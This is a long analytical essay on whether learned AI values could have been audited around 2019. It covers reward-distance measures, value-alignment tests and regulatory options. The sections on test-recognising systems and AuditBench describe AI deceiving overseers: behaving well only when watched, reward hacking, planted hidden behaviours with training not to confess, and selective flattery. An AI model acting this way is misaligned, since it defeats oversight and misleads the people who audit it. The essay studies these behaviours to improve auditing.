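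In one study, 60 people compared two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. The better policy crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, so their crash rates were hard to tell apart, but the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often, while people who had watched a minute of driving or a random selection of situations did not. By inspecting critical states, an auditor could have detected a difference between the policies that was hard to see in their crash rates.

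The method works less well at revealing omissions. If a car gives no weight to pedestrians away from crossings, they will not appear among its critical states, and the inspector has to notice their absence. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people different accounts of a policy for Pong. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced people's trust. Leaving out a critical state did not reduce trust significantly, although there were weak signs that people then took control more often. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless account would still have taken control unnecessarily in a critical state.

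The inspector's judgement is the reference standard, and Huang and colleagues accepted that it may differ between people. They also left open what to do about a policy that performs very well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspected it would fail in unfamiliar situations. A regulator could have required the inspection and recorded the inspectors' decisions, but had no pass mark to give them.

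### What a thousand clean tests would show

Several of these instruments end with a count of failures. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 situations independently and at random, and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the system acts. A home robot that makes 200 decisions a day could still fail about four times a week.

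As with the 300 care-home situations, the figure applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose 1 in 10,000 situations is a fire, and a care robot does the wrong thing in every fire but makes no other mistakes. The chance that 1,000 tests include no fire is about 90%, so the robot will probably pass. The auditor's statement would be true, since a failure rate of 0.01% is well below 0.3%, but the robot would still fail residents in every fire.

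The tests also have to be independent. A hundred situations from each of ten care homes provide less evidence than a thousand that each come from a different home, because a robot that misunderstands one home may fail there repeatedly. The auditor needs a right answer for every situation as well. The arithmetic measures only how often a system departs from the reference standard, whether or not that standard is correct.

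### Systems that recognise a test

Sampling also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a capable agent could learn to behave well only when tested, and compared this with diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. In one of their gridworlds, a supervisor is present half the time, and the agent loses points for crossing a certain square only when the supervisor is there. The test checks whether the agent behaves the same way when the supervisor is absent.

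In that gridworld, the language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* averaged 25.8 on the visible score and 12.3 on the hidden one. An auditor who went by the visible score would have thought them about twice as good as they were. This is limited evidence about real audits, because the gridworld openly shows whether the supervisor is present. But since 2025, developers have also reported language models producing unprompted statements that they seem to be in a test. An auditor can therefore no longer assume that a model can't detect a test, though a model that detects one doesn't necessarily behave differently.

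The most serious problem for the sampling argument is that a system might distinguish tests from ordinary use. If it can, a thousand clean results put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but provide almost no evidence about its failure rate elsewhere. An auditor in 2019 could have reduced this risk by drawing test situations from real use or by inspecting logs after deployment. The risk was minor for the systems of the time, which mostly played games and moved simulated robots, but it would have mattered more for a rule meant to cover later systems too.

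### Where an audit was feasible

By the end of 2019, an auditor could have checked learned values for a narrow task with an agreed reward. Suppose a city and the makers of self-parking cars agree to deduct 100 points for a collision, 10 for hitting a kerb and 1 for each second taken. Each car learns to park by watching human drivers. The auditor draws 1,000 car parks from a secret generator, runs the car's software in simulations of them, and passes the software if its average score is within 5 points of the best known program's. This test was feasible with the science of the time, and any laboratory with the generator could repeat it.

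An auditor could best check a learned objective when people could write the correct one down, but in those cases a developer could simply program it in. Value learning attracted interest because for many tasks people couldn't do this. Researchers partly got around the problem by testing a method on tasks where they knew the reward, then using it where they didn't. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on games with known scores, then used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Success on the first tasks gives some reason to trust the method on a new one, provided that the new task and the people teaching it resemble the old ones.

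The learning methods were also limited. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites tests from 2018 in which the leading IRL methods failed at Atari games, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. A regulator who required IRL systems to learn a household's values would have been asking for far more than they could do with a video game.

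| Instrument | Defined object | Reference standard | Measurement procedure | Pass mark | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out behaviour | Actions in recorded situations | What the person did | Count the matches | Easy to set | Yes, with the records |
| Feature matching | Totals of listed features | The person's totals | Compare the totals | Largest gap allowed | Yes, with the same records and features |
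| Regret against a known reward | Reward lost | A reward function that researchers wrote | Simulate and subtract | Easy to set once the units are fixed | Yes |
| Probabilistic limit on regret | Regret under plausible reward functions | Demonstrations and a model of the person's errors | Sample, compute and sort | Highest limit allowed | Yes, if auditors use the same model |
| Predicting comparisons | Predicted preferences | Raters' answers | Score predictions on new pairs | Different for each task | Partly, since raters differ |
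| Hidden performance function | Behaviour in a small test world | A score that the designers wrote | Run the agent and read the score | Possible for each world | Yes |
| Critical states | The choices that the system rates as most important | The inspector's judgement | Review a sample | None | Inspectors may disagree |

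## Tests that compare a system with a known reward function

Suppose the auditor of self-parking cars already knows the right reward function, because the city and the manufacturers have agreed on the points for collisions, kerbs and time. In 2019 the auditor could still test a car only by watching it park. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a test can mislead. A car that has learned the right rewards may park badly because its training never found a good policy. A system may also behave well with the wrong rewards. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B will still go to A. If A becomes unavailable, the robot will go to C, the user's last choice.

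Within a year, researchers had published two better tests. One measures the distance between a learned reward function and the true one, and the other checks a system's values with a short set of questions.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues published their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in June 2020. It has three steps.

The auditor begins by removing potential shaping, the kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, and M the average of m over all states. Each reward R(s, a, s′) then becomes

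C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

The man who walks to work past a café illustrates this effect. In one description he loves breakfast, and in the other shaping has moved the reward onto the path. The example assumes that every move not listed below has a reward of 0 before shaping, and that the auditor weights home, café and office equally in the averages.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping | Either one after the correction |
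|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 0 | 9 | −0.17 |
| Café to office | 10 | 0 | 5.17 |
| Home to office | 5 | 5 | 1.83 |

For the original rewards, m is 3.33 for the café and 1.67 for home, and M is 1.67. The reward for moving from home to the café therefore becomes 0 + 0.9 × 3.33 − 1.67 − 0.9 × 1.67 = −0.17. The shaped rewards give the same result.

Next, the auditor draws a sample of moves and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Finally, the auditor converts the correlation to a distance between 0 and 1:

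distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Without the correction, the two descriptions of the man have a correlation of −0.998 across the three moves in the table, which makes them look like opposites. After the correction, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Correlation also doesn't depend on units, so a developer can't improve the result by dividing every reward by 100. A robot that had learned the exact reverse of what its user wants would have a distance of 1.

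### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a robot acts optimally for its learned rewards, its regret under the true rewards is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the true rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is larger when the auditor's sample leaves out moves that the robot or an ideal policy would make. The limit still applies in environments where actions have different consequences, as long as the sample covers the moves that occur there. A rule about values needs a limit that holds across environments, which a test of behaviour in one environment can't provide.

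The limit is very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and an evenly spread sample, K can be as high as 400. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, the limit on regret can then be 64,000 times the distance. No policy in such an environment can have a regret above 20, so the limit is informative only for distances below about 0.0003.

The experiments are more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues trained reward functions for a simulated maze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The training data came from a program that knew the true rewards. They trained new agents on each learned reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true rewards. Scores closer to zero are better.

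| Reward function | Distance, random sample | Distance, expert sample | Distance, mixed sample | Score, original maze | Score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by IRL, from states | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
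| Learned by IRL, from states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The IRL rows are the best evidence that auditors in 2019 lacked a useful tool. IRL trains a policy alongside the reward function, and the two policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as agents trained on the true rewards. An auditor who watched these policies would have passed both systems, but the learned reward functions were far from the true one, and new agents trained on them did badly.

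Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to defeat the test. It matches the true one everywhere except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert never needs to go there, so samples of either kind make Mirage look nearly perfect. The mixed sample exposes the fault because it combines the expert's ability to get around the wall with random wandering. The paper recommends covering a broad range of plausible situations, which requires someone to decide which situations are plausible.

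The same dependence appears in the paperclips and staples example. Suppose a robot estimates θ at 0.10 when the person's θ is 0.40. If the auditor compares the values of the three original batches, the distance is 0.11. Adding the batch of 60 paperclips and 60 staples raises it to 0.26. A rule that set the maximum distance at 0.2 would therefore have to specify which batches to compare.

All these calculations use the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that this is rarely available outside benchmarks, where researchers write the rewards themselves. They suggested training a substitute reward function on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward function, and a product's reward function is within 0.10 of the substitute, then the product's is within 0.15 of the true one. But establishing the 0.05 still requires the true reward function.

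Their other suggestion was to compare the reward functions learned by different methods and give more credence to the largest cluster of similar ones. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a mistake. For example, several programs that learned from the retired man's spending could all wrongly infer that he values poker.

### Later corrections

EPIC includes moves that are impossible in the training environment, because they might become possible later, but a learned reward function may give meaningless values for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore introduced DARD, a measure that uses knowledge of what actions lead to, to avoid evaluating a learned reward function far outside its training data. DARD is meant for environments that will not change much between testing and use.

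Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) made a more serious criticism in *STARC*. They argued that an auditor should compare regret with the gap between the best and worst results the robot could achieve, whereas EPIC's guarantee compares it with the size of the rewards. Suppose a person's rewards depend mostly on the weather, which her robot can't affect, and slightly on what the robot does. If the robot's reward function is right about the weather but reverses her preferences about everything else, its rewards will correlate almost perfectly with hers. The EPIC distance between them will be close to 0, even though the robot makes the worst available choice every time.

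STARC measures correct this by also removing differences that don't affect how policies rank in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. These results nearly settle the mathematical question of how to compare two known reward functions in a small, fully described environment.

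In simulations with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. These figures are far better than the weak agreement among the measures that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in 2016. Keeping EPIC's correction but changing how rewards were scaled and how the gap was measured reduced the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, so a regulator would have to specify the whole formula.

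Setting a pass mark is also difficult outside small environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate STARC distances, which range from 0 to 2, from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward function should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the reversed reward function was 1.71. The estimates ranked the candidates correctly, so an auditor could use them to tell which of two products was closer to the reference, but a pass mark of 0.5 would have failed a product whose reward function was correct.

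STARC gains accuracy by taking the environment into account, which EPIC was designed to avoid. An auditor using STARC would therefore have to repeat the measurement for each kind of care home or road.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, first released in December 2020, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) quote the Asilomar principle on value alignment and ask how a person could efficiently check that a robot meets it. They write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to define and analyse this problem. If they are right, a regulator in 2019 had no formal account of the test to copy into a rule.

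In their definition, a robot with policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if, for every starting state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V* is the best value achievable from s under the person's reward function, and V^π is the value the robot achieves. The robot's regret must therefore be at most ε wherever it starts. Exact alignment means ε is zero. The robot that mistakes a θ of 0.40 for 0.10 is 5-aligned on the old menu but not on the new one, where its regret is 6. Brown and colleagues also defined a good test as one that uses as few questions as possible while keeping the rates at which misaligned robots pass and aligned ones fail within set limits.

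Such a test gives a regulator something to test, a pass mark and error rates. It compares the system with the person's reward function, which the paper assumes is the ground truth.

### Consistent and aligned rewards

Brown and colleagues show that a robot can have the wrong reward function even when the person's behaviour is optimal under it. They call the set of all reward functions that make the person's behaviour optimal the consistent reward set. For the woman who always goes to her garden and stays there, this set includes a reward function that values the garden and kitchen equally, and a robot with that reward function may keep her in the kitchen.

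The aligned reward set excludes such cases because it contains only reward functions for which every optimal policy is also optimal for the person. In this example, a reward function must satisfy R(garden) > R(kitchen) to be in the set, so one that gives both the same reward is left out.

The same idea works with more features. If rewards are weighted sums of features, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. An auditor can compute the inequalities once from the person's reward function, discard the redundant ones, and use the rest to test any robot. In one small world, a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The test needs only two questions, whether the robot prefers finishing at the goal to wandering on land and whether it prefers walking on land to walking in water.

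Brown and colleagues proved that four kinds of query can verify exact alignment. The table gives the numbers for a reward function with 10 features, in an environment where each action has at most four possible results.

| What the auditor can obtain from the robot | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The weights of its reward function | 1 |
| Its reward for particular states | At most 10 |
| Its estimates of long-term value for states and actions | At most 50 |
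| Its preferences between pairs of trajectories | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

The first three let the auditor work out the robot's weights. Preferences give inequalities directly, so the auditor never has to learn the weights.

### Why watching actions is not enough

An auditor who can only put a robot in a situation and see what it does can't verify exact alignment with any finite number of observations, because the robot may choose partly at random. If it takes the wrong action at a crossing 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. More tests lower that chance but never to zero. Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't fully solve the problem, because a robot that is indifferent between the kitchen and the garden could choose the garden in every test. An auditor who could read the probability of every action in every state could verify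 alignment in a small environment.

Brown and colleagues tried three shortcuts that use actions alone, including a version of the critical states that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2018. In simulated grids, critical states led to many redundant questions, and the results depended heavily on the threshold. A method adapted from research on teaching machines selected the situations that reveal the most about a reward function. It was almost always right, but it occasionally passed a misaligned robot. For many purposes a regulator could accept such errors, as regulators accept imperfect medical tests.

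### The driving experiments

A real person usually can't write down her reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences. In a driving simulator, a program with a hidden reward function simulated a person and compared pairs of trajectories. The researchers turned its answers into tests and used them on many other reward functions, some aligned and some not. The best tests classified all of them correctly, and one of these needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers helped little.

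With human answers, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the researchers had tried to make about half of the reward functions aligned. They supplied the preferences themselves, and they decided which reward functions were really aligned by watching one optimal trajectory for each and judging whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into. The 72% therefore measures agreement between two sets of the researchers' own judgements. This was only a pilot study, but accuracy fell from 100% when a person replaced the program that supplied the reference standard.

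### Two environments for every situation

The paper proves that a tester who can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it needs only two environments to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards.

The tester first rescales the person's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. In each of two test environments, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the method allows an error of ε(1 − γ)/2 = 0.05 in each reward. If a state is worth 0.60 to the person, the gamble there has a 55% chance of leading to the best state in one environment and a 65% chance in the other. The robot should refuse the first gamble and accept the second. If it makes the corresponding choices in every state, all its rewards are within 0.05 of the person's.

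Amin and Singh needed about 27 environments for 1,000 states because their method had to infer the rewards. The new test needs only two because the tester already knows the person's reward for each state. The robot still has to make nearly 2,000 choices, which is easy for software. But obtaining the rewards from the person would require something like Amin and Singh's experiments.

### What the exam assumes

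The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always maximises some reward function. This assumption lets a tester predict the robot's behaviour elsewhere from a few answers. A neural network trained on many tasks may not pursue any single reward function consistently, and a network that answers questions differently from how it acts could pass the tests while behaving badly.

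The tests also assume that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features, which Brown and colleagues call their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be complicated, that a neural network can learn them, and that newer methods help robots detect when a feature is missing. These are reasonable grounds to expect the assumption to become easier to satisfy, but none of them helps with a preference that neither the auditor nor the robot has represented, such as the one for coloured staples.

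A narrow product could in principle have met both assumptions in 2019, and the mathematics of the consistent reward set dates from 2000. The test was therefore missing mostly because nobody had developed it. With it, the city could have checked what its parking cars had learned as well as how they parked. The test would not have worked for the care robot, because there was no known reward function to compare its answers with.

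### Language models with a planted fault

A finished language model is harder to examine this way because it contains no list of weights on named features for an auditor to read. Researchers have instead planted an unwanted behaviour in a model and tested whether an investigator can find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether the investigator's answer is right.

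In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They used 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

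The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
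| Conversation, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

Investigators had the most difficulty with the models trained on demonstrations and with the stronger method against confessing. They found these models' behaviours 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points. Human investigators have done better on at least one model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. Stronger AI investigators might also do better.

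One planted behaviour resembles the Mirage reward function. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treats everyone else normally. Investigators who relied on conversation rarely found this behaviour because they had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. Investigators with that tool found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

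A regulator could use such models to test auditing methods, requiring each to find at least 80% of planted behaviours before anyone relies on it. None of the methods in the table would qualify. A clean result from one of them would also be weak evidence that a product has no hidden behaviour. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has one, and an investigator finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 30%.

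The real figure could be worse, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The success rates are therefore comparable to the eye-disease screener's sensitivity, and the experiment didn't measure anything comparable to its specificity. False alarms are a real possibility, since the models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have. The answer key is also incomplete, because Llama had quirks of its own before the training, so an investigator could get no credit for reporting a genuine fault.

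Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. Finding a planted fault is a narrower task than checking a model's values. The organisers chose behaviours that most readers would consider undesirable, so nobody had to decide whether the rest of the model's conduct was right.

### Inferring a language model's objective

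*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies IRL to language models. Its three-stage audit begins by using Bayesian IRL to estimate, from demonstrations, how probable different objectives are. Brown and Niekum had used the same approach to limit regret without knowing the true rewards. The framework was developed for detoxification (making a model avoid toxic language) and also tested on helpfulness. The paper leaves factual accuracy and bias to future work.

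Here an auditor uses IRL to infer a machine's objective, whereas usually the machine uses it to infer what a person wants. This reduces some of the obstacles, because an auditor can put a language model in thousands of invented situations, repeat each one exactly and offer it dangerous choices in simulation, none of which is possible with a care-home resident. Goals are still hard to distinguish from mistakes, since a toxic sentence might reflect the model's objective or a failure to recognise an insult.

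The auditor would still need a reference standard to compare with the estimated objective. For toxic language, the standard could be labels from human raters, with a limit on disagreement. A standard for helpfulness is harder to set, because people who ask for the same advice may want different things from it.

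## Requirements on the process or on written rules instead

Regulators often control things they can't measure directly. A food inspector can't test every meal, so the law requires kitchens to keep their fridges cold and record the temperatures. A regulator in 2019 could similarly have set rules for how developers teach their systems values, or required the systems to follow written norms. That possibility is a serious objection to the claim that nobody could have audited value learning.

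### A process clause for 2019

The clause below is an invented example, but every part of it uses ideas published by 2019. It applies to household robots that learn how to spend their owners' money.

*For each robot, the developer shall keep a file that accurately states:*

1. *whose behaviour the robot learned from, and over what period;*
2. *which model of human error the robot assumes;*
3. *which features its reward function may depend on, and which ones the developer considered and left out;*
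4. *which tests the developer ran and their results, including agreement with at least 90% of the owner's choices in a period not used for training;*
5. *when the robot stops to ask its owner, which shall include any payment that it thinks has less than a 90% chance of being the one the owner prefers.*

An auditor could have worked from this text, because it meets all five conditions for an auditable requirement:

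| Condition | How the clause meets it |
|---|---|
| Defined object | The developer's file and the robot's match with it |
| Reference standard | The clause, for what the file must contain; the file, for how the robot must work |
| Measurement procedure | Read the file, inspect the code and training records, and rerun the tests |
| Pass mark | Five complete and accurate entries, 90% agreement, and a question whenever confidence is below 90% |
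| Independent repetition | Yes, for anyone with the same access |

Suppose the retired man who plays online poker buys one of these robots. The developer trains it on one year of his payments and tests it on the next, when he spends his spare money on poker in 11 months out of 12. The robot always chooses poker, so it agrees with him 92% of the time. The developer states in the robot's file that it assumes noisy rationality and that its features are the type, size and date of each payment. The robot assigns a 95% probability to his preferring poker, so it never asks him. The developer has complied with the whole clause, but the robot pays for poker while the roof leaks, and it has learned the wrong values by every standard for his £200 except revealed preferences.

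A regulator who heard about this case could improve the clause by requiring the robot to ask whenever an owner's spending conflicts with what he says he wants. The robot would then have to check with the man, who says he would like to give the money to his grandson. But this works only because the regulator now knows about this kind of conflict. The roof would still go unrepaired, since the man neither spends money on it nor mentions it in his answers.

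The fifth entry has a further weakness. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) considered whether a system's willingness to ask for human input could signal how well its goals match a person's. In economics, a signal is informative if it is harder to send for those who would have to fake it. Being overruled is worse for a misaligned system, because the person's choice is further from its own. But they warn that the number of requests alone may not be enough to judge alignment, because a system could ask about decisions where it has little to lose and act alone on the rest. They present this as a speculative concern about future systems that act strategically. An auditor of the household robot would still have to check which payments it asks about, as well as how many.

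The clause also covers only how the robot learned, not how it later affects its owner's behaviour. Osoba and colleagues cite simulations of predictive policing in which programs that seemed fair used records of discovered crime and produced runaway patterns of unequal treatment. A robot that tops up a poker account every month would likewise help create the spending records it keeps learning from.

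A process rule is worth having if following the process usually leads to the right result. A food regulator can check this by comparing food poisoning cases in kitchens that follow the rules and kitchens that don't. To check the process clause this way, someone would have to find out whether robots from compliant developers had learned the right values, which requires the missing reference standard. Researchers could do this only for simulated people, as Shah and colleagues did. A regulator could have used such results to favour one model of human error over another, but not to estimate how often robots with complete files had learned the right values for real owners.

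### Norms that an inspector can read

The other option was to regulate the rules inside the machine. Arnold and colleagues, who described the ShopWorld thief, argued that a system can be accountable only if it explicitly represents legal, ethical and moral principles and uses them to make decisions. People judge an act partly by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If someone is in pain, one helper may call a nurse while another rushes over to hold the person's hand. Both follow the same norm, but a record of their movements doesn't show this.

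A learned reward function is also hard to read. In *AI Ethics*, a post on his research blog, Kasenberg (2017) observed that anyone who checks what a robot has learned through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds only a relationship between numbers. He thought a robot should ideally learn principles that a person could examine and easily check.

A more technical argument is that some norms depend on the past, while an IRL reward function normally depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant has to pay rent today depends on whether she has already paid this month. Arnold and colleagues gave an abstract example, which we can picture as a robot in a corridor between a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot must go on to whichever room it did not come from, but its state in the corridor is the same either way. Any rule based on that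 state alone will sometimes send it back where it came from, so no reward function of the usual kind can express the norm.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a test of this with a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of consenting to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot should provide care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. The researchers generated 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, trained an IRL program on them, and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps, either caring for a patient who had refused or neglecting one who had agreed.

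The experiment is weaker evidence against IRL than it appears from those figures, because the researchers left the patient's current wishes out of the state. Adding one item, "the last signal was consent", would remove the problem. Kasenberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that a designer who knows which facts about the past to include already more or less knows the norm, so there is little left to learn. Including the whole past would not work either, because the robot would then never be in the same state twice. The reply is convincing for a robot that must learn unfamiliar norms, but much less so for a regulated product with a known purpose, since any designer of care robots should think of consent.

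Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a rule written in a formal logic of time. It selects short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less often than someone acting at random would. It measures how badly a record of behaviour breaks a rule by the smallest number of moments that would have to be deleted for the rest to comply, with later moments weighted less. The consent rule takes only a few lines in this logic. An auditor could read it, compare it with the law on consent, and search the robot's logs for care given after a refusal, which is a much clearer audit than any test of the robot's reward function.

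Norm inference is also limited, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged, because it can use only the propositions that designers have given it, such as "consent given" and "consent withdrawn". A resident too confused to signal a refusal can't withdraw her consent under the rule, so the robot could follow the rule and still care for her against her wishes.

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid of rules and learning, in which the system first finds the actions that best satisfy its norms, then chooses among them by learned reward. In their example, a grid of nine squares has two goals, and the one that is easier to reach is forbidden. An ordinary learning system goes to the forbidden goal, while one with the norm takes the longer route to the other. Similarly, a norm that debts come first would make the retired man's robot repay his neighbour. An auditor could confirm that the norm works,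 but what the robot does with the man's money in months when he owes nothing would still depend on its learned reward function.

### Why written rules have gaps

Arnold and colleagues accepted the usual objection to their approach, that programming morality entirely by hand would be intractable, and expected machines to learn further norms from instruction and observation. But norms learned this way are learned values in a more readable form, so an auditor would still have to know whether they are the right ones. Readability does help, since residents of a care home could read through a written list of norms and strike out the ones they reject, but they are less likely to notice what is missing.

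Lawyers and economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every situation, but people can hardly ever write one, because they can't foresee everything and drafting takes time. Some terms are also "non-contractible", meaning a court could not verify at a reasonable cost whether someone had kept them. For example, both parties may know that a carer was unkind without being able to prove it. Auditors face a similar problem, because they usually can't verify a value that a court can't.

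Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that machines, too, will need some way to consult these outside norms.

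They didn't think a fixed list of norms could meet that need, and compared writing one to writing a complete contract. Even "don't break the vase" has exceptions. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need to treat injured people, nobody will care about a vase. But if the patients regard the vase as sacred, they may think breaking it makes their recovery less likely.

A regulator could have accepted the gaps and relied on courts to fill them. The rule could have required a robot to act as a reasonable helper would, and made its maker liable for the damage when it didn't. The law holds people to a similar standard without measuring their values. But a court judges one event after it happens, with evidence about that particular vase and those particular patients. An auditor has to decide before the sale, for situations nobody has yet described, and two competent auditors could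 disagree about what a reasonable helper would do in them. Liability may therefore be a sensible way to control household robots, but it doesn't provide an auditable requirement.

Written requirements can also make the unmeasured part of a job worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Mechanics who are paid for each repair have a reason to recommend repairs that a car doesn't need. The process clause has the same weakness, because the easiest way for a developer to reach 90% agreement with an owner's past choices is to have the robot copy his habits, including the ones he regrets.

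### Leaving the method to private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the goals of AI regulation and license private companies to act as regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, dates the first preprint to December 2019, just before the 2020 cutoff. Each AI developer would have to choose a licensed regulator, pay for its services and obey its rules. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they missed the government's goals. Clark and Hadfield hoped that the chance of profit would draw engineers and investment into better ways of monitoring AI.

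The scheme works only if the government can tell whether a private regulator has succeeded. Clark and Hadfield suggested that goals could be metrics or principles. For self-driving cars, the government might limit accident rates and congestion. For drones, it might limit the likelihood that a malicious user could get into the software, and test this by having its own people try. The 2023 version adds hiring, where a private regulator might have to show that it had achieved non-discrimination or a certain demographic balance. An auditor can assess all of these without knowing what values any system has learned.

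Clark and Hadfield began their paper with two kinds of risk, including a mismatch between a system's goals and the true goals of the people it affects. If a government had made it a goal to prevent such mismatches, private regulators could have competed under their proposal to develop better tests, and this competition might have produced the reward-comparison methods of 2020 sooner. But the government would still have had to decide whose goals count and check the results against them.

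Credit ratings show how private oversight can fail when nobody checks the results. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and US regulators relied on those judgements for decades while barely supervising the agencies. Since the 1970s, borrowers have paid for their own ratings. Orange County had the highest possible rating for a bond issue a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and in 2008 whole classes of top-rated securities were downgraded to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield concluded that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. A default eventually exposes a bad credit rating, but no comparable event would reveal that a private regulator had wrongly certified the poker robot's values.

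The second example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after the US aviation authority had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing. A 2015 government report had found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing delegated work and had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Inspectors had concentrated on checklists and small paperwork errors instead of the systems most important to safety. An auditor applying the process clause could easily make the same mistake, because checking that a file is complete is much quicker than finding out whether its model of human error suits the owner.

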